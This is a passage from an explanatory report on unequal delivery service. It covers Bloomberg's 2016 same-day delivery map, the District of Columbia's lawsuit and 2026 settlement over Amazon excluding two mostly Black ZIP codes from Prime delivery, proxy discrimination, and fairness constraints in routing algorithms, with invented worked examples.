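Foodinho's case suggests that an order to add human review does not easily change the underlying system. The authority ordered the company to add it in 2021 and found in 2024 that the company had made no significant changes. This evidence is limited because the 2021 decision had been annulled and was not in force during any of the later inspections. But most of the disputed practices continued for a year after Italy's highest court reinstated the decision.

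The evaluation that the directive requires every two years could achieve more than reviews of individual decisions, because it can reveal a pattern and oblige the platform to change the rule that causes it. Its value will depend on whether workers' representatives get data detailed enough to find such patterns. Unions can also gather their own evidence. NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), a handbook for union officials, includes template letters that couriers can use to request their data and object to an automated decision. Replies to several hundred of these requests from the same city could show whether couriers who strike or fall ill get fewer shifts afterwards.

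## Neighbourhoods left out of fast delivery: Amazon Prime in Washington, D.C.

Operators also decide how fast each neighbourhood gets its parcels, and slow delivery harms customers rather than couriers. In June 2022, Amazon stopped sending its own vans to two mostly Black ZIP codes in Washington, D.C. About 48,000 people there kept paying full price for Prime, Amazon's fast-delivery subscription. The District sued in December 2024, and in October 2026 Amazon agreed to pay $8.25 million. A similar dispute over same-day delivery arose in 2016.

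### Bloomberg's map of same-day delivery

In April 2016, the news agency Bloomberg compared the areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery with census data on race. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) explains the method. Amazon's website told shoppers only whether their own ZIP code had same-day delivery, but the page's source code contained the full list. The reporters laid the listed ZIP codes over small census areas and calculated what share of each racial group lived inside the delivery area.

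About 77.6 million Americans lived in the same-day areas, according to the technology news site GeekWire. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in one. In New York, Amazon served all of Manhattan, Brooklyn and Staten Island, but not the Bronx or some mostly Black parts of Queens. In Chicago, it reached about 2.2 million people and left out about half a million on the mostly Black South Side. Fortune (2016) reported that community leaders complained that such areas have few grocery stores and many residents without cars, so people there need delivery more than most.

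The gap was starkest in Boston, where Amazon left out three ZIP codes covering Roxbury but served the neighbourhoods on every side of it. Roxbury's population was about 59% Black. In Boston magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury*, Amazon vice president Craig Berman says of the service area, "Demographics play no role in it. Zero." He calls Roxbury "an anomaly".

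Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon used race. The company said it considered the distance to the nearest warehouse, local demand, the number of Prime members and whether its carriers could deliver until 9 p.m. every day. Distance is a weak explanation for leaving out Roxbury, because vans were already serving the streets around it. Low membership could explain the gap, but Amazon refused to give the reporters data on where its members and warehouses were, so nobody outside the company could check.

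Amazon soon promised to add Roxbury, the South Side and the Bronx. About two weeks after the analysis appeared, it extended the promise to every ZIP code in the 27 cities with same-day service, according to Fortune's *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (2016). Retail Dive reports that Amazon promised the same for any city it entered later. The quick reversal suggests that Amazon could afford to serve these areas, but not that doing so was profitable.

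### How a rule that ignores race can follow racial lines

Suppose a city has 100 neighbourhoods of equal size, 60 mostly white and 40 mostly Black. The operator offers fast delivery wherever at least 20% of households are members. Membership costs money, and the mostly Black neighbourhoods are poorer on average, so only 16 of them (40%) qualify, compared with 48 (80%) of the mostly white ones. Black residents are half as likely to get fast delivery, as in Bloomberg's four cities, even though the operator has no data on race.

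People often call this proxy discrimination, because another variable, here the number of members in an area, stands in for race. Deleting race from the data doesn't prevent it. In a segregated city, race is strongly correlated with address, and so with anything that varies by address, such as income or distance from a warehouse built near richer customers.

A rule based on areas also makes each customer's delivery speed depend on their neighbours. A household in a neighbourhood with 19% membership gets slow delivery even if it pays the same fee and orders every day. JD Nelson, a Roxbury resident who had been a Prime member for three years, told Bloomberg that people a 15-minute walk away got a service he didn't.

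The gap can then become permanent, because fast delivery is itself a reason to join. Membership might climb from 22% to 26% in a neighbourhood that has it and stay at 18% in one that doesn't. The next year's data would then seem to confirm the operator's choice of neighbourhoods. The operator could break this cycle by offering fast delivery everywhere for a trial period and measuring demand afterwards.

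Membership numbers can't explain what happened in Washington in 2022, because the two ZIP codes had nearly 50,000 Prime members, almost half their population. Amazon said the reason was attacks on its drivers. A safety rule can also divide neighbourhoods by race if attacks are concentrated in poor neighbourhoods and most of those are Black.

### The exclusion of 20019 and 20020

The two ZIP codes lie east of the Anacostia River and include Anacostia, Deanwood, Kenilworth and Fort Dupont, according to Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery*. From June 2022, Amazon relied on outside carriers such as UPS and the US Postal Service to deliver there. Amazon called this an "exclusion" internally. The DC Office of the Attorney General alleges in *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8* that the company knew this would slow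 deliveries and did not tell existing or new members.

The attorney general's figures show a steep drop:

| Prime parcels delivered within two days | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code 20019 | over 72% (both ZIP codes) | 25% |
| ZIP code 20020 | over 72% (both ZIP codes) | 24% |
| All of Washington | lower than in 2023 | over 74% |

The exclusion is by far the most likely cause of the decline. Service in the two ZIP codes had been close to that in the rest of the city, and it became much worse while the city's average improved.

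Amazon replied that since 2022 it had delivered nearly 1.5 million products within two days to Prime members in the two ZIP codes (Hadero, 2024, *Lawsuit*, Associated Press). This is consistent with a rate of 24%. The District counted more than 4.5 million packages over four years, or about 1.1 million a year. If orders were steady and 72% arrived within two days before June 2022 and about 24.5% afterwards, roughly 1 million packages would have arrived that fast since the start of 2022. At about one and a half products per package, that matches Amazon's figure.

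According to the suit, Amazon's representatives responded to members' complaints by saying the delays were "never on purpose" or implying that each was a one-off. Amazon spokesperson Kelly Nantel called the claims "categorically false". She said there had been "specific and targeted acts" against people delivering Amazon packages in the area, and that the company had changed its routes and delivery times for the "sole reason" of protecting drivers. She also said shoppers always see at checkout when an order will arrive, and that Amazon had offered to work with the attorney general to reduce crime.

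*DC AG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026), a post on the Washington blog PoPville, reprinted the announcement of the settlement on 1 October 2026. Amazon will refund $7.25 million in membership fees and pay the District $1 million in penalties. The settlement also requires safeguards so that customers can make informed decisions about Prime if Amazon excludes an area again. Amazon had resumed full service in April 2026.

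The attorney general said affected members would get back nearly half of what they paid during the exclusion, which implies total fees of about $15 million. If all 48,000 had paid $139 a year for the full 46 months, the total would have been about $25.6 million, so many of them probably joined late, left early or paid a reduced price.

In 2017, the local news site DCist reported that Amazon's restaurant delivery service, since closed, skipped several parts of Washington, including one of the two ZIP codes. This does not show that Amazon's later concern for drivers was a pretext, because couriers have to collect hot meals nearby, so a neighbourhood with few restaurants is hard to serve for reasons unrelated to crime.

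### Race, deception and unequal service

People can object to the exclusion on the grounds that it discriminated by race, that Amazon deceived people about a service they had paid for, or that unequal service is wrong in itself. The District's lawsuit is based on the claim of deception.

A claim of racial discrimination would have been harder to win. If a court required proof of intent, the District would have needed evidence that Amazon chose the area because of its residents' race. Under a rule against indirect discrimination, like the one the Bologna court applied to Deliveroo, intent would not matter, but Amazon could try to justify the exclusion. Protecting drivers from attack is a much better justification than any Deliveroo offered for penalising sick couriers.

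To prove deception, the District needed to show only what Amazon had promised, what it delivered and what it told people. *DC AG Sues Amazon for Failing to Deliver Prime Membership Benefits*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, lists the alleged violations: Amazon advertised speeds that members in the two ZIP codes mostly did not get, gave misleading reasons for delays, and failed to warn current or prospective members that an ongoing exclusion would slow their deliveries.

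Amazon's point about checkout dates is only a partial answer, because an accurate date helps a shopper decide whether to buy one item but not whether to pay $139 for a year of Prime. Someone making that decision would want to know that only about one parcel in four arrives within two days. An accurate date also doesn't excuse telling a customer that a deliberate policy was an accident.

The complaint about unequal service itself has the least legal support. The attorney general, Brian Schwalb, said Amazon had "every right to make operational changes" but objected that it had made this one covertly. The settlement's safeguards likewise leave room for Amazon to exclude areas again. Like most of the American quota laws, the settlement relies mainly on disclosure, and it sets no minimum level of service.

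Unequal service can be unfair even when it is disclosed. MIT Technology Review (2016) pointed out that Amazon had presented Prime as a form of equality because every member paid the same $99 fee, and that the map of same-day delivery areas undermined this. Disclosure would let residents cancel or ask for a discount, but their parcels would not arrive any sooner. Disclosure helps least where people have few shops nearby, and the two Washington ZIP codes have few shops and little fresh food.

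### What a citywide average hides

Suppose that 90,000 of a city's members get their parcels in one day and the other 10,000 wait three days. The mean is

(90,000 × 1 + 10,000 × 3) ÷ 100,000 = 1.2 days

A manager who sees only this number has no reason to worry. The median doesn't show the problem either, because it is one day however long the 10,000 wait. Only separate figures for each area show it, which is why the District's comparison by ZIP code was effective.

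An optimiser that minimises mean delivery time will also tend to preserve the gap between the groups. If another plan delivered to the first group in 1.2 days and the second in 1.5, the mean would be 1.23 days. The program would reject this plan because the mean is slightly higher, even though the gap would shrink from two days to 0.3.

Now suppose that the operator could give the second group one-day delivery by spending $2 more on each of its 5,000 parcels a week. The total is $10,000 a week:

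| Who pays | Cost per member per week | Cost per member per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 members | $0.10 | $5.20 |
| Only the 10,000 slower members | $1.00 | $52.00 |

Equal service adds less than 4% to a $139 fee if all members share the cost, but 37% if only the members with slower delivery pay for it. Some of those members would probably rather wait. The example's half a parcel a week per member is realistic, since the District's figures give about 0.45. The extra cost of $2 per parcel is invented, and the real cost could be much higher in a remote area.

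The operator might still refuse to pay for equal service, which costs $520,000 a year in this example, as much as the fees of about 3,740 members. If the operator counted only fees, it would find equal service worthwhile only if it expected more than a third of the slower group to leave without it. Counting the profit on what those members buy would lower that threshold.

### Fairness in the routing calculation

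The usual routing formula adds up drivers' time and lateness without distinguishing between customers in different places. Researchers change this mainly by limiting the gap between areas or by rewarding improvements for the worst-served area. A limit on the gap is a constraint:

minimise cost

subject to max(Tᵣ) − min(Tᵣ) ≤ Δ

Here Tᵣ is the average delivery time in area r, and Δ is the largest gap that the operator will accept. The other approach changes the objective function instead:

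maximise S + λ·min(sᵣ)

S is the share of all requests that the operator serves, sᵣ is the share in area r, and λ is the weight on the worst-served area. With λ at zero, the program optimizes only S.

In an invented example, a van has 300 minutes for same-day deliveries. The near area has 80 requests that take three minutes each, and the far area has 40 that take six minutes each.

| Goal | Near area served | Far area served | Total deliveries |
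|---|---|---|---|
| Most deliveries | 80 (100%) | 10 (25%) | 90 |
| Gap of at most 30 percentage points | 62 (77.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 81 |
| Best result for the worst-served area | 50 (62.5%) | 25 (62.5%) | 75 |

Full equality cuts the number of deliveries from 90 to 75, and the cap on the gap cuts it to 81. Because the van's time is fixed, people in the far area gain deliveries only if people in the near area lose them. The operator could instead serve everyone in the near area and 25 people in the far one by adding 90 minutes of driving, a 30% increase.

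The operator can satisfy a cap on the gap by making the fast area slower without helping anyone else. But if the objective is based on the worst-served area, slowing one area improves the objective only if the program uses the time to serve another.

*Same-Day Delivery with Fair Customer Service* (Chen, 2020) cites Amazon's 2016 exclusions as a reason for the research. Chen divides a city into regions and uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to train a dispatcher to raise both the total service rate and the lowest regional rate. In simulations, this reduced unfairness between places and between times of day. When customers expected good service, the fair policies eventually did better than a policy that aimed only to raise the total rate, presumably because badly served customers stopped ordering. An operator can therefore benefit from fairness, but only if customers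 can leave and the operator plans far enough ahead to account for their lost orders.

Pricing can also exclude people from fast delivery. *Stochastic Dynamic Pricing for Same-Day Delivery Routing* (2019) cites earlier work in which a dispatcher that could decline some requests served more customers overall but neglected areas far from the depot. The paper compares two pricing systems, one that charges more for longer distances and one that charges according to how much each order would disrupt the van's other deliveries. When customers were spread evenly, fewer distant customers chose same-day delivery under both systems, but the second kept more of them. The paper advises companies either to avoid overcharging parts of their delivery area or to shrink it.

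Shrinking the service area can make the figures look fairer while making some people worse off. If the operator in the van example drops the far area, it serves 100% of the remaining requests and the gap disappears. A regulator using any of these measures would first have to set the area being measured, so that neighbourhoods outside the service still count.

Several 2026 papers suggest that large improvements in fairness can cost fairly little. *A Dynamic Inventory Rationing Model for Last-Mile Delivery of Medication* (2026) studies how to supply rural health workers in Liberia when there is too little medicine for everyone. Its model minimises operating costs minus a weighted fairness score. Compared with a policy that pursued only fairness, it cut operating costs by about 6% and kept about 98% of the fairness score. Doubling the weight on fairness from 0.25 to 0.5 improved fairness substantially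 and raised costs only slightly. A fixed allocation cost slightly less than the model but was much less fair.

Rural Liberia differs from Washington because the medicine is scarce. Even the fairness-only policy met about 62% of a health worker's needs on average, so the program mainly determines who goes without. In Washington, Amazon's vans had reached the two ZIP codes without difficulty in 2021.

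*Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (2026) considers a vehicle that distributes donated goods and learns each site's needs on arrival. It measures unfairness as the gap between the best- and worst-supplied sites. Most of the improvement in fairness came from choosing a better route rather than from dividing the goods differently at each stop. If one site's needs are known in advance, the vehicle should visit it last, because the driver can set aside its share and learn about the uncertain sites first.

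Computing time is another problem. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) maps where the delays from coordinating driverless passenger cars fall in Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco, and compares methods for spreading them more evenly. It limits each run to two hours, and in some settings the program can't assign the whole fleet at once in that time. Two hours might be acceptable for overnight planning, but same-day dispatch has to respond within minutes.

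None of these papers measures what equal service would cost Amazon. They also let the user choose the weight λ or the gap Δ, and a company that chooses its own weight can set it close to zero.

### Drivers' safety and customers' claims

If Amazon's account of the attacks is correct, its drivers had a strong claim to protection. Kelley Drye mentions reports of carjackings, and drivers for Amazon's contractors are under so much pressure to finish their routes that few could safely refuse to deliver on a dangerous street on their own. When an operator excludes an area, drivers don't have to make that decision.

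At the District's volumes, Amazon would need roughly 108 vans a week, each carrying 200 parcels, to serve the two ZIP codes. If thieves attacked one van in every 2,000, an invented rate, there would be about three attacks a year. The exclusion lowered the share of parcels arriving within two days by about 48 percentage points, which makes about 540,000 parcels late each year, or nearly 200,000 for each attack avoided. Many customers would accept a late parcel to spare someone a carjacking, but the case for the exclusion is weaker if attacks are rarer or can be prevented another way.

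The exclusion may also have moved the danger to other workers, since UPS and Postal Service drivers still delivered in the same streets. If thieves specifically targeted Amazon vans, as Nantel's statement suggests, the switch to these carriers could have reduced the number of attacks. If thieves would rob any delivery van, the switch protected Amazon's drivers by exposing other carriers' drivers to more robberies. Crime records for all carriers before and after June 2022 would show which happened.

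Amazon had less drastic options, such as using unmarked vans, delivering only in daylight or opening staffed pickup points. It could also have put a second worker in each van. At $27 an hour, the rate Google uses to illustrate driver pay, that would cost $270 for a ten-hour shift, or $1.35 a parcel on a 200-parcel route. This is less than the $2 in the earlier example, but it would put two people at risk in each van instead of one.

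Amazon says it adjusted delivery times as well as routes, so it may have tried some of these measures. But the exclusion lasted almost four years. A temporary exclusion with a published review date would have been easier to defend, because Amazon would have had to show every few months that the danger remained. It is unclear whether crime fell before the vans returned in April 2026, whether Amazon found a safer way to deliver, or whether it was responding to the lawsuit.

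Drivers' safety could justify slower delivery, but it did not require Amazon to hide the change. Amazon could have told members that outside carriers now delivered to their address and offered them a lower fee, without sending drivers back into the area.
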